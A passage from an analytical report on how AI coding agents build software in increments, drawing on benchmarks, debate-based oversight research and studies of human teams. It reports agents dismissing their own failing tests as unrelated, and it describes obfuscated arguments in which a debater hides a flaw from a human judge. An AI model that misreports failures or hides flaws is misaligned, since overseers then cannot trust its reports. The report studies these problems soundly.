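| Broken earlier behaviour | The stock slice hides sold-out products, so old orders that link to them show an error | The new check never opens an old order |
| Property of the whole | Pages are slow, or personal details survive | The property depends on many features or on realistic amounts of data |
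| Decay of the design | Four features each calculate the basket total in their own way | Every copy gives the right answer today |

Making decisions before dividing the work prevents some mismatches between the parts, but agents often write insecure or slow code even within a single task. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a security benchmark on which the strongest of six frontier agents wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1% of 450 tasks. On another benchmark, with 498 tasks on making programs faster, agents achieved on average less than 0.23 times the experts' speedup. Tests of a feature's behaviour would miss both problems.

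### Agents that extend their own code

Several recent benchmarks have agents build on their own earlier work. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 73 features from the histories of 53 software projects and divides each into the 2 to 10 stages in which its developers had extended it. An agent receives the specification for one stage at a time and works in one continuous session. Hidden tests run after every stage, but the agent does not receive the results, and faulty work is left in place. A separate set of tests then covers the whole feature.

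Ten agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and the whole-feature tests in 28.5%. Faults that appear only when the stages are combined explain little of this drop. The published figures imply that every stage passed its own tests in 205 of the 730 runs, and that the whole feature failed in only 11 of those. Most of the 205 runs were on short features, so the rate could be higher for long ones.

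Far more often, the agent built on a stage that was already faulty. Agents passed a stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. The gap was almost as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, so difficult features don't explain it. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When its own final test failed, the agent usually dismissed the result as unrelated or as an old problem, and it rarely checked by running the test on the earlier code.

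*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) used longer sequences. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects, and the agent starts a new conversation for each request. Agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains ended with every hidden test passing. If each request had an independent 5% chance of failing, only 36% of chains would have no failures, so the gap alone isn't evidence of faults caused by combining the parts.

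Over a whole chain of requests, models often broke behaviour that had worked earlier. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a test that had passed earlier went on to fail. Spread evenly over 20 requests, that is about 2% per request, which would be easy to overlook in a short trial.

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether agents' code is in itself harder to build on than human code. They had agents carry out the same later request on the developers' code, on agent code that had passed every test, and on agent code with an undetected failure. Every model's success rate on the verified agent code was within 4 percentage points of its rate on human code. Agents failed about twice as often on the code with an undetected failure.

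In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with sequences of three changes. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer later tasks when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers' changes. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task. In those cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). The typical change was only 17 lines long, so three changes may be too few for the design to deteriorate.

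Both studies support checking each increment before building on it. But all the work in them was delivered in increments, so neither study compares increments with a single unbroken run, or compares slices with layers.

Agents may find it harder to make parts work together in web applications. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) wrote an average of ten successive requests for each of 32 web applications and had an AI model test the results in a live browser. They identify making features work together across requests as a key challenge.

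### Slow decay of the design

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of the code as well as its behaviour. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, which are successive versions of a specification. Each specification describes only what a user or another program can observe, so the agent chooses the design and has to work with it at later checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, so an agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout the program has to rewrite much of it.

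The first measure, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is roughly the number of independent routes through a function. Erosion is the share of a program's mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines has a mass of 120. Ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each have a combined mass of 120. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

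Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to a program's main function, which grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Erosion averaged 0.68 and verbosity 0.44 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human projects. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint as per human commit (a saved change). That comparison is weak, because a checkpoint adds a whole set of features and a commit may alter only a few lines.

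Snorkel AI's public results page, *SlopCode Bench*, listed newer scores in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was 0.16, below the human average in the original study, but its erosion was still 0.56. It passed 16.3% of checkpoints, the highest score but only slightly above the 14.8% of the best model in the original study. A checkpoint counts as passed only if all earlier behaviour still works. Even when only the new checkpoint's tests counted, GPT-6 Astra passed just 31.6%, so most of the difficulty lies within the individual checkpoints.

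| Model | FeatureArc: first stage | FeatureArc: whole feature | BOBA-Bench: whole chain | SlopCodeBench: checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 66.7% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 53.2% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.4% | 31.5% | 51.2% | 12.2% |

A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid helped agents start with cleaner code. It lowered average erosion by 34% to 58% on three models, but two of those models passed fewer checkpoints. For most models, the code still got worse as the work went on.

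None of this shows that working in increments causes decay. Programs become more complicated as they do more, and a program written in one run might be just as eroded at the same size. Testing this would require giving one group of agents all the requirements at the start and comparing their finished code with that of agents that worked in increments. SlopCodeBench has no such group. It includes a prompt that tells agents to plan before coding, but they couldn't plan for requirements they hadn't yet seen. FeatureArc and BOBA-Bench also reveal requirements one at a time.

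Part of the problem may be that agents learn some requirements late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which models did 39% worse on average when instructions arrived in pieces than when they arrived together, perhaps because the models committed to early guesses. The experiment didn't involve coding agents, but late disclosure is avoidable here. The owner of the web shop knows all ten features from the beginning, so an agent can read the full list while building only the first.

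### Whether sound parts guarantee a sound whole

Factored cognition is the idea that people or AI models can solve a hard problem by dividing it into small questions, answering each one separately and combining the answers. If this works, a person who cannot check the whole solution might still be able to check each piece.

Checked parts guarantee a correct whole only if every part satisfies its contract and the contracts together imply what the customer asked for. In the refund example, each slice could satisfy its contract and the combined result could still be wrong, because neither contract specified whether the stored discount applied to the order or to an item.

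Debate, a method for training AI models, directs a person's attention by dividing claims into smaller ones. One model makes a claim and divides it, an opponent chooses one of the smaller claims to challenge, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The dispute starts with the reviewing model's claim that a function returns the wrong value, then narrows to one call to a library, and then to which version of that library the real system uses. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

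This fails if the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't tell where. Suppose a debater claims that 2,021 is prime and divides the claim into "no divisor from 2 to 10", "no divisor from 11 to 20" and so on. The claim about 41 to 44 is false, because 2,021 is 43 × 47, and anyone can find this by trying each number. For a suitable 600-digit number, a quick test can still show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its divisors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Both debaters then know that one of the smaller claims is false, but neither can identify it.

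To a judge, a long argument with one hidden flaw looks almost the same as a sound one, because nearly every step the judge examines is correct. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after finding that people who debated physics questions could often construct such arguments. Someone can also deliberately spread a fault over several parts, so that each looks harmless alone.

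These faults are easier to notice in software, because a person can test a finished online shop and see that a refund is wrong without knowing which part caused the error. There may be no such test for a long research report or a business plan.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which one model, the prover, makes a claim, and its opponent, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw.

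1. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that subclaim further, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains.

After the opening round, the prover gains by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false but neither model can identify it, so the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another similar round the error is at most 0.01, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

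An honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. In a stable argument, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few faulty studies won't reverse the majority, and ρ is 4.

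By the same definition, ρ is 10 for a claim that all ten features of the shop work, because each could fail on a different occasion. An honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) in a debate with *d* levels of division. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so the training signal would be much weaker. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on overlapping evidence better than jobs in which every part must work. For mathematical claims, the paper suggests machine-checked proofs instead.

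If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects even a true claim, which is safe but not always useful. The estimator's work also grows in proportion to 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

The proof applies to idealised debaters, and its guarantee holds on average, not for every question. An earlier version had an error in the main theorem, which the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability. They leave open what happens if human judges make systematic mistakes or if a prover hides information in the subclaims. The method is a promising answer to obfuscated arguments in theory, but it can't yet be used to approve a finished job.

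### Checking the whole job

**Regression checks** find earlier behaviour that has broken, if an earlier check covered it. They should also run after repairs, because repairs can break things. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told agents that verification had failed and allowed one repair. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, but the share of chains in which a passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Regression checks wouldn't find the refund fault, because no earlier check combined a discount with a partial return.

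Combination tests can find these faults, but even ten features form 45 pairs. If each pair independently has a 1% chance of clashing, the chance of at least one clash is 36%. A planner can start by testing features that use the same data, such as discounts, refunds and the sales report. One test could simulate a customer who buys two discounted mugs, returns one and closes her account, then check the sales report and search every table for her name.

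SpecBench provides some evidence on such tests. In one task, agents built databases with separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, which combined these functions in single queries. When Zhao and colleagues added combination tests to the visible set, the gap between visible and hidden scores on this task fell from 35 points to 9. But the gap grew by 25 points on a task to build a compiler, and hardly changed on several others. The researchers conclude that combination tests help agents that can fix the problem but wouldn't otherwise notice it.

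**Tests of the whole system's properties** need realistic conditions. After every increment, the harness can load pages from a copy of the shop with thousands of products and record how long they take. The limit should apply to a page's total load time, because if each increment is allowed to add 0.1 seconds, ten increments can make the page a second slower without failing a check. For security, a program can test known kinds of attack and confirm that one customer can't open another's orders, but it can't try every attack.

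**Scheduled redesign** deals with decay before the code becomes hard to change. When requirements have emerged gradually, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends rewriting the accepted decisions, constraints, interfaces and open questions as one specification, and restarting from that. In the shop, an agent could redesign after every few features, for example by replacing the four calculations of the basket total with one, and use the regression checks to confirm that nothing else changed. A rising erosion score could prompt an earlier redesign. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, a developer's opinion piece, argues that reviewers also need to understand how the parts fit together, which is a reason to involve a person. A redesign can introduce new faults, and none of these benchmarks tested whether scheduled redesign slows decay.

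**A final check against the original request** can find requirements that were lost when the planner divided the job. The checker should work from the owner's words, not the specifications of the increments, and look for evidence of each thing the owner asked for. The last increment's check is a poor substitute for this one. In FeatureArc, 273 runs passed the tests for the last stage, but 69 of them failed the tests for the whole feature. By the published totals, 58 of those 69 had already failed an earlier stage, so a check after every stage would have caught most of them sooner.

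A final check comes late, so the harness should run the automated parts of it as soon as the features they need exist. The check also doesn't cover requirements that the request leaves out, so a slow shop will pass if the owner never mentioned speed.

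## What studies of human software projects found

The benchmarks in which agents extend their own code had no comparison group that did the whole job in one run. Human software projects allow rougher comparisons, because teams differ in how finely they divide their work and how often they deliver it. Most of this evidence comes from surveys and project records, which can show that a practice is correlated with good results but not that it causes them. None of the evidence compares end-to-end slices with layer-by-layer plans.

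### Prototypes, sub-cycles and tests at Hewlett-Packard

In *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices* (2003), MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues surveyed the managers of 29 software projects at Hewlett-Packard. The median project involved nine people, lasted 14 months and produced 70,000 new lines of code. The researchers measured quality by the number of defects customers reported per month per million new lines of code in the first year after launch.

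Sub-cycles, one of the recorded practices, are internal increments in which the team builds and tests part of the product's functionality before going on to the next part. An early prototype is a form of delivery because customers see it. Tests at check-in run whenever a developer adds code to the shared program, so they are frequent checks.

| Practice | Correlation with defect rate | Change in defect rate predicted by the final model |
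|---|---|---|
| Sub-cycles | −0.42 (*p* = 0.060) | Not in the model |
| More functionality finished before the first prototype | 0.74 (*p* < 0.001) | 27% lower if customers see a prototype at 20% instead of 40% |
| Tests at check-in | −0.38 (*p* = 0.087) | 36% lower |
| Design reviews | −0.55 (*p* < 0.05) | 55% lower |

The last column starts from an application project with no design reviews or tests at check-in, where customers first see a prototype when 40% of the functionality is ready. The model predicts 35.6 defects for this project. In the web shop, moving from 40% to 20% would mean showing the owner a prototype after two features instead of four. Projects with earlier prototypes also had higher productivity. Predicted output rises from 18.1 to 26.5 new lines of code per person per day, an increase of 46%, although the article reports it as 35%.

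Sub-cycles are the practice closest to the checked increments an agent might use, but the evidence that they help is weak. They were associated with fewer defects, but the association disappeared once the statistical model included the other practices. Perhaps sub-cycles help mainly by making early prototypes and frequent tests possible, in which case their benefit would appear in the model as an effect of those practices. This is hard to determine from the data because only about seven of the 29 projects did not use sub-cycles. The published *p*-values also imply that the correlations are based on about 21 projects.

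The results for prototypes and tests are stronger, but managers chose these practices themselves. A team with an easy project may show a prototype sooner and also leave fewer defects.

### Frequent delivery and client benefit

Several Norwegian surveys measured how often clients or users received finished functionality. This is different from checking each increment, because an increment can pass its acceptance check without anyone outside the team seeing it. The surveys also recorded respondents' opinions of how much the project benefited the client, but did not count faults.

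Jørgensen (2016), in *A Survey on the Characteristics of Projects with Success*, asked 63 software professionals about their last completed project and put follow-up questions to 64. Projects that used agile methods, in which teams plan in short rounds and expect requirements to change, generally did better than others. But agile projects without frequent delivery or a flexible scope brought clients less benefit than the average project.

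Holgeid and Jørgensen surveyed 71 people at a seminar on large agile projects for *Benefits management and agile practices in software projects*. The median rating was "very high" for the 49 projects that released software to production at least four times a year, and halfway between "acceptable" and "high" for the 20 that released less often (*p* = 0.002). Their other 2020 survey, *Practices connected to perceived client benefits of software projects*, covered 73 recent and 74 older projects and found the same association. Competent organisations may both release often and satisfy their clients, so these results don't show how much frequent releases contributed.

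A follow-up to Jørgensen's first survey suggests that frequent delivery helps when many requirements change. *Scope Creep or Embrace Change?* (2018) covered 70 projects and counted one as successful only if it did well on client benefits, technical quality, cost, time and efficiency. Among agile projects, 31% succeeded when more than 30% of the requirements changed, compared with 15% when fewer changed. This higher success rate appeared only in projects that delivered more than four times a year. When fewer requirements changed, frequent delivery made no difference to the success rate. These groups were too small for significance tests, and only four non-agile projects had many changes.

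This pattern fits Hunt and Thomas's argument for tracer bullets, that customers change their minds once they see the product. In the same survey, 78% of respondents said requirements changed because people learned something during the project.

Comparisons of whole methods have less consistent results. In *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?* (2018), Jørgensen examined 101 projects and counted a project as acceptable if its benefits, cost and time were all at least acceptable. Among small projects, 72% of the agile ones and 60% of the non-agile ones were acceptable. Among large projects, 67% of the agile ones were acceptable, but none of the nine medium or large non-agile projects were.

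*Projects VS Continuous Product Development* (Tanilkan and Hannay, 2023) found no significant difference in perceived benefits between users and non-users of agile methods, or between users and non-users of linear methods such as the waterfall model. The survey could have missed a moderate difference, because only 14 of the 93 respondents had not used agile methods. More than a fifth of the agile users had also used a linear method, so the name of a team's method is a poor guide to how often anyone checked its work.

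These surveys give some reason to let the web shop's owner try each feature as the agent finishes it, especially if the owner is still deciding what the shop should do. They provide almost no evidence about whether an internal acceptance check finds more programming faults.

### Short, even work cycles

In test-driven development, programmers work in very small increments. They write a test for one piece of behaviour, write the code that passes it, tidy the code and start again. Each cycle takes a few minutes. If the method works, the reason could be the short cycles or writing the test first.

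Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to separate the two. They ran five-day workshops at two companies and collected 82 records from 39 professional developers, with each record covering one programming task. Some developers had instructions to write tests before the code and others to write them after. In practice they mixed both orders, so the researchers analysed what each person did. Software in the programming tool recorded every cycle, which ended when all the current tests passed. The researchers then ran their own acceptance tests on the finished program and measured quality as the average percentage that passed, counting only the features a developer had attempted.

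The model that best balanced fit and simplicity was:

quality = 77.7 − 0.34 × *L* − 0.43 × *V* − 0.25 × *R*

Here *L* is the median cycle length and *V* measures how much the lengths varied, both in minutes, and *R* is the percentage of cycles that the software classed as refactoring. The model leaves out the percentage of cycles in which the developer wrote the test first, because it did not help to predict quality. Fucci and colleagues cite two earlier controlled experiments that kept cycle lengths comparable and also found no benefit from writing tests first.

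Cutting the median cycle from 49 minutes, the longest in the data, to eight would raise predicted quality by about 14 points, while a further cut to four minutes would add only 1.4 points. The model is a straight line, so it can't show whether cycles eventually become too short.

The association is modest, with length, variation and refactoring together explaining 12% of the differences in quality. The result for variation was not statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.09). Nobody assigned developers to long or short cycles, so skill may explain part of the result. An earlier study that Fucci and colleagues cite found that experts differed from novices most in the length and evenness of their cycles. Working in five-minute cycles would not give a weak developer, or a weak agent, an expert's judgement.

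This study is relevant to the size of increments but not to the choice between slices and layers. All the cycles were far smaller than a typical feature. In the largest task, the program already had its screens and data access, and the developers only added rules in the layer between them. A coding agent could use equally short cycles with either kind of plan.

The timing of developers' own small tests made no measurable difference. This doesn't suggest that an acceptance check can wait until the work is finished, because the researchers had fixed the requirements in advance and the developers knew them from the start. Fucci and colleagues note that writing tests first may still help people discover missing or mistaken requirements, an effect this study couldn't measure.

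Fucci and colleagues suspect that the negative result for refactoring came from developers adding new, untested behaviour while they reorganised code. The software could not distinguish this from pure reorganisation. If they are right, an agent that redesigns part of the web shop should do so in a separate increment, without adding features.

### Whether late faults cost more to fix

Many arguments for early checking rely on the belief that a fault takes far more work to fix the longer it stays in a program. Textbooks often give the example of a mistake in the requirements that takes 50 or 100 times as much work to fix during testing as it would have taken immediately. This is plausible because one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests.

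Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of the claim that delayed issues are harder to resolve to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related works. Boehm's figures came from large systems built in the 1970s, and he had found that the cost of fixing faults rose much less with delay in small projects. A later paper listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data. Other evidence was mixed. At one workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that faults in large projects cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery as early on. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some kinds of non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

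Menzies and colleagues then analysed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. For each fault, developers had logged the phase in which it entered, the phase in which they removed it, and the time they spent. The table compares their results for requirements faults with ratios often quoted from Boehm.

| Where the team removed a requirements fault | Cost ratio quoted from Boehm | Median time in the 171 projects | Ratio in the 171 projects |
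|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 1 | 13 minutes | 1.0 |
| Design review | 5 | 10 minutes | 0.8 |
| Code inspection | 10 | 13 minutes | 1.0 |
| Integration test | 50 (all testing) | 33 minutes | 2.5 |
| System test | 50 (all testing) | 24 minutes | 1.8 |

The time needed to fix faults from the design and coding phases grew even less. Across all the phases, the only statistically clear increase was for faults from the planning phase, which took eight minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect may occur in some projects but isn't a general law.

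The study is strong evidence against a fifty-fold growth in repair time before delivery in projects like these, but it can't rule out a doubling. Repair times varied widely, especially for requirements faults found in system tests, so the statistical test could have missed a real doubling. Faults that survive until a late phase may also differ from those that reviewers catch early.

The projects were also unusual because they all used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews, which the employer of two of the researchers had developed. Teams removed 44% of the faults before coding began. Many teams also worked in increments, and half the projects lasted 61 days or less, so a fault had little time to spread. The records stop at delivery, so they leave out later repairs, which are often the most expensive. The study therefore can't show what would happen to a team that checked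 nothing until the end.

With an agent, how long a fault remains matters less than how much work relies on it. An agent can build several features on a wrong database design within an hour, while a human team might take weeks. But the agent can also rewrite those features quickly, so the repair may still take little labour. If repair effort were the only concern, a late check might often be good enough.

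There are two stronger reasons to find an agent's faults early. First, agents do worse when they build on faulty work, as they did in the FeatureArc benchmark. Menzies and colleagues measured how long repairs took but did not measure how many new faults an old one caused. Second, writing more code can't repair some damage, such as losing the delivery addresses for the web shop's old orders.

### AI use and unstable releases

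More recently, DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals about AI-assisted software development. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as an amplifier of both the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones.

RedMonk (2025), a technology analyst firm, reports that AI use was associated with lower throughput (how much software teams deliver) in DORA's 2024 survey, but with higher throughput in 2025. In both years, AI use was also associated with more instability, meaning that releases more often failed or needed urgent repair.

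These associations come from surveys and could have several explanations. Teams may produce changes faster than they can check them, AI may introduce more faults into each change, or organisations with unstable software may adopt AI more eagerly. The associations also concern AI use in general, so they don't show whether smaller batches of work would reduce the instability. The steady share of reverts that He and colleagues found at one company doesn't contradict DORA's result, because many faults don't lead to a revert.

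### What carries over to agents

Fatigue is a reason to give people short pieces of work. Agents don't get tired, but their accuracy can fall as their context fills up. A harness can then start a new session immediately, whereas a tired person has to rest, so an agent's increments don't need to fit into a working day. The human reviewer still gets tired, so the code review studies apply more directly than most research on how teams organise their work.

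**Learning** carries over less well to agents. When a test exposes a developer's mistake, the developer can fix the program and remember not to repeat the mistake. Early feedback improves an agent's later sessions only if the lesson goes into the progress record or the file of shared decisions.

Agents work faster than people, so copying human schedules is misleading. Fucci and colleagues recommend cycles of five to ten minutes, but an agent may write a whole feature in that time. Suppose an agent works ten times as fast as a person and makes faults at the same rate per unit of work, while the tests take as long to run as before. During each test run, the agent could do ten times as much work as a person could. By the √(*CM*) rule, the best increment then contains √10, or about 3.2, times as much work, which the agent finishes in about a third of the time. An eight-minute human cycle would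 become a cycle of about two and a half minutes for the agent. This assumes that the aim is to finish sooner. If the aim is to save money, what matters is the price of running the tests relative to the price of the agent's work.

Human teams deliver in increments mainly because requirements change, but that reason applies to agents only in some jobs. A team that delivers four times a year shows its client something every three months. An agent might finish the entire web shop in a day or two, so the owner would see a working product early even if the agent delivered it all at once. Smaller deliveries would still help if the owner's reaction to the first few features was likely to change the rest. When the requirements are settled, as when translating an existing program, the value of increments depends on whether they help people and programs find faults, which the surveys of client benefit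 didn't measure.

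## Trials of increments on AI agents

Researchers can rarely persuade two human teams to build the same product in different ways, but they can easily have the same model start the same job a hundred times under different plans. Few researchers have tested increments this way. Most of the trials that come close varied several things at once, and none compared end-to-end slices with a layer-by-layer plan.

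### Sprints and waterfall

Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, made the closest direct comparison. They used MetaGPT, a program in which several agents play the roles of a software team, and organised the team in three ways:

- Under **waterfall**, the agents write the requirements, the design, the code and the tests in that order, and never return to an earlier stage.
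- Under the **V-model**, they follow the same order but pair each stage with its own tests, such as acceptance tests for the requirements.
- Under the **agile** process, they work in sprints, which are short rounds that each run from requirements to testing and deployment.

The teams built 11 small programs, including Snake, Tetris, an expense tracker and a QR code generator. Each of four language models built every program once under each process, for a total of 132 runs. People then tested the programs by hand.

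| Process | Median failure rate in manual tests | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 40% | 30,787 | 450 seconds |
| V-model | 90% | 29,783 | 226 seconds |
| Waterfall | 100% | 13,720 | 118 seconds |

The gap between 40% and 100% is large, but the statistical evidence for it is weak (*p* = 0.041). The test suggests that the three processes differ somehow, but it doesn't show that sprints beat waterfall. It was also one of five tests, and a standard correction for five tests would require *p* < 0.01. Ha and colleagues call the advantage in quality "tentative rather than conclusive".

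Sprints used about twice as many tokens as waterfall, so the extra computation might explain the result. The V-model counts against this, because it used about as many tokens as sprints and still failed 90% of the tests. (The paper's text gives somewhat different medians from its table, with the V-model using the most.)

A more serious problem is that the waterfall team couldn't fix the faults its tests exposed, whereas agents working in sprints could revise their work. The trial may therefore have measured the benefit of repairing a program after testing it, rather than the benefit of working in increments. An agent can also make such repairs once, at the end of an unbroken run. Letting the waterfall team make repairs would have separated the two explanations.

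The result is also weaker evidence about long jobs today because the programs were short and the models were weak by current standards. The median waterfall program had 475 lines, and two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, were small even for early 2025. At least half of the waterfall programs failed every manual test, whereas current models can write a game like Snake in one attempt.

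The trial also did not test layer-by-layer plans, which divide the code itself. Waterfall's stages are kinds of activity, such as design and testing, and the agents wrote each program's code in a single stage.

The researchers divided the number of bugs that the agents' own tests found by the number of tests, which gave medians of 35.6% for sprints, 18.5% for waterfall and 8.3% for the V-model. They took the high figure for sprints as a sign of better testing, but it could equally mean that the code had more bugs to find. The measure isn't a detection rate, because nobody knew how many bugs the code contained. The trial didn't measure detection delay or localisation.

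### Waterfall without an incremental rival

Waterfall's poor results may come partly from the process itself, whatever it is compared with. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (Shafin, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) compared a waterfall team of agents with a single direct request to the same model, and no team worked in increments. The 100 tasks came from ClassEval, a benchmark in which each task is to write one Python class, a group of related functions that share data.

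| Model | Classes fully correct, direct request | Classes fully correct, waterfall | Waterfall without the testing stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 21% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 46% | 32% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 22% | 17% |

Two of the three models did much worse with the full waterfall process, even though the developer agent had up to three rounds to fix faults that the tests exposed. Haiku's share of correct individual functions instead rose from 37% to 63%, probably because only three of its classes used an undefined name with the waterfall process, compared with 51 when it was asked for the code directly.

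One possible reason for the losses appears in an earlier study, *SOEN-101* (Lin, Kim and Chen, 2024), in which teams of GPT-3.5 agents wrote single functions. When a task asked for a function that reports whether a dictionary (a Python data type) is empty, the waterfall agents added a check that the input was a dictionary. The benchmark's test supplied a different data type, so the check made the function fail. Similarly, in the ClassEval results for GPT-4o-mini, the number of classes that failed because the code rejected a value rose from 7 to 25 under waterfall. Some of the losses may therefore come from code that accepts a narrower range of values than the tests use.

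Lin and colleagues also tried a process modelled on Scrum, a form of agile development. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the agents solved 64.4% with a direct request, 69.5% under waterfall and 75.2% under Scrum. The gap between waterfall and Scrum is far smaller than the one Ha and colleagues found, and in this trial the waterfall agents did send test results back to the developer. This is consistent with the suspicion that repair explains much of the larger gap, but the two studies' models and tasks differ too much to confirm it.

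A single function also can't be divided into increments. Scrum instead added meetings in which every agent commented on the problem. Testing made the most difference. Without it, the share of problems solved fell by between 17% and 56% of its previous value, depending on the process and the benchmark.

### Anthropic's two harnesses

Anthropic's engineers have built much larger programs in increments. Their harness from November 2025 followed the loop that Prabaker and Wilson describe. One agent lists the features, all marked as failing, and later sessions build them one at a time. The list for a copy of the chat website claude.ai had over 200 entries, according to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. One entry was that a user can start a chat, send a question and see the answer, which is a small end-to-end slice.

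The agent tries each feature in a browser. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a summary of Anthropic's advice, the agent may edit only the field that records whether a feature passes, so it can't quietly delete a requirement or make one easier. But the agent also decides when to change that field, so it is checking its own work.

Anthropic's harness from March 2026 used separate agents to plan, do and evaluate the work. For a game-making tool, the planning agent divided 16 features into ten sprints. Before each sprint, the working and evaluating agents agreed on the criteria for completing it, including 27 for the level editor alone. The evaluating agent then used the program as a customer would and tested its programming interface and database. A sprint failed if the work fell below a fixed threshold for depth, functionality, visual design or code quality.

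*How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* reports that the harness took six hours and cost $200, while a single agent given the same one-sentence request took 20 minutes and cost $9. Only the harness's game responded to the player, but for $200 the engineer could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result. Nobody measured how often a single agent produces a working game, but if one attempt in ten did, and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 22 would work about 90% of the time. The harness's game was also a larger product, though it still had faults that the evaluator had missed, mostly in features that a user reaches only after several steps.

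The engineer then tried to simplify the harness with a drastic cut, but the results got worse and it was unclear which parts had mattered. The engineer began removing one part at a time instead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work, which gave the engineer a further reason to simplify. The engineer removed the sprints first, so the agent now built the whole program in one stretch and the evaluator examined it only at the end.

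The test job was to build a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. After a round of repairs, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording sound, and that users couldn't resize or split clips. Each of these features could have had its own check as soon as the agent said that feature was ready.

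The engineer concluded that the newer model no longer needed the sprints, and that a separate evaluator is worth its cost only for work beyond what the model does reliably alone. This agrees with the square-root rule, under which a more reliable agent should go longer between checks. But it is one engineer's judgement, and the published comparisons are between single runs that differed in several ways. The game maker and the music program were different jobs, built by different models, and the later harness also had new instructions about adding AI features. Nobody built the music program with Opus 4.6 and sprints, so the runs can't show how many of the missing features an earlier check would have caught, or what that would have saved.

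### Removing one part of a harness

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of dividing a job separately from the effect of checking it. The harness splits an everyday request, such as researching a topic and revising a slide presentation, into at most six subtasks. After the last subtask, a verifying model compares the result with the original request, and an agent repairs any defects it reports. Nothing checks the subtasks individually. The researchers switched the splitting and the checking on and off across the same 104 tasks, all with the model GLM-5.2.

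| Version | Average score (0 to 1) | Average minutes | Tasks with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 52 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 54 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 51 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 58 |

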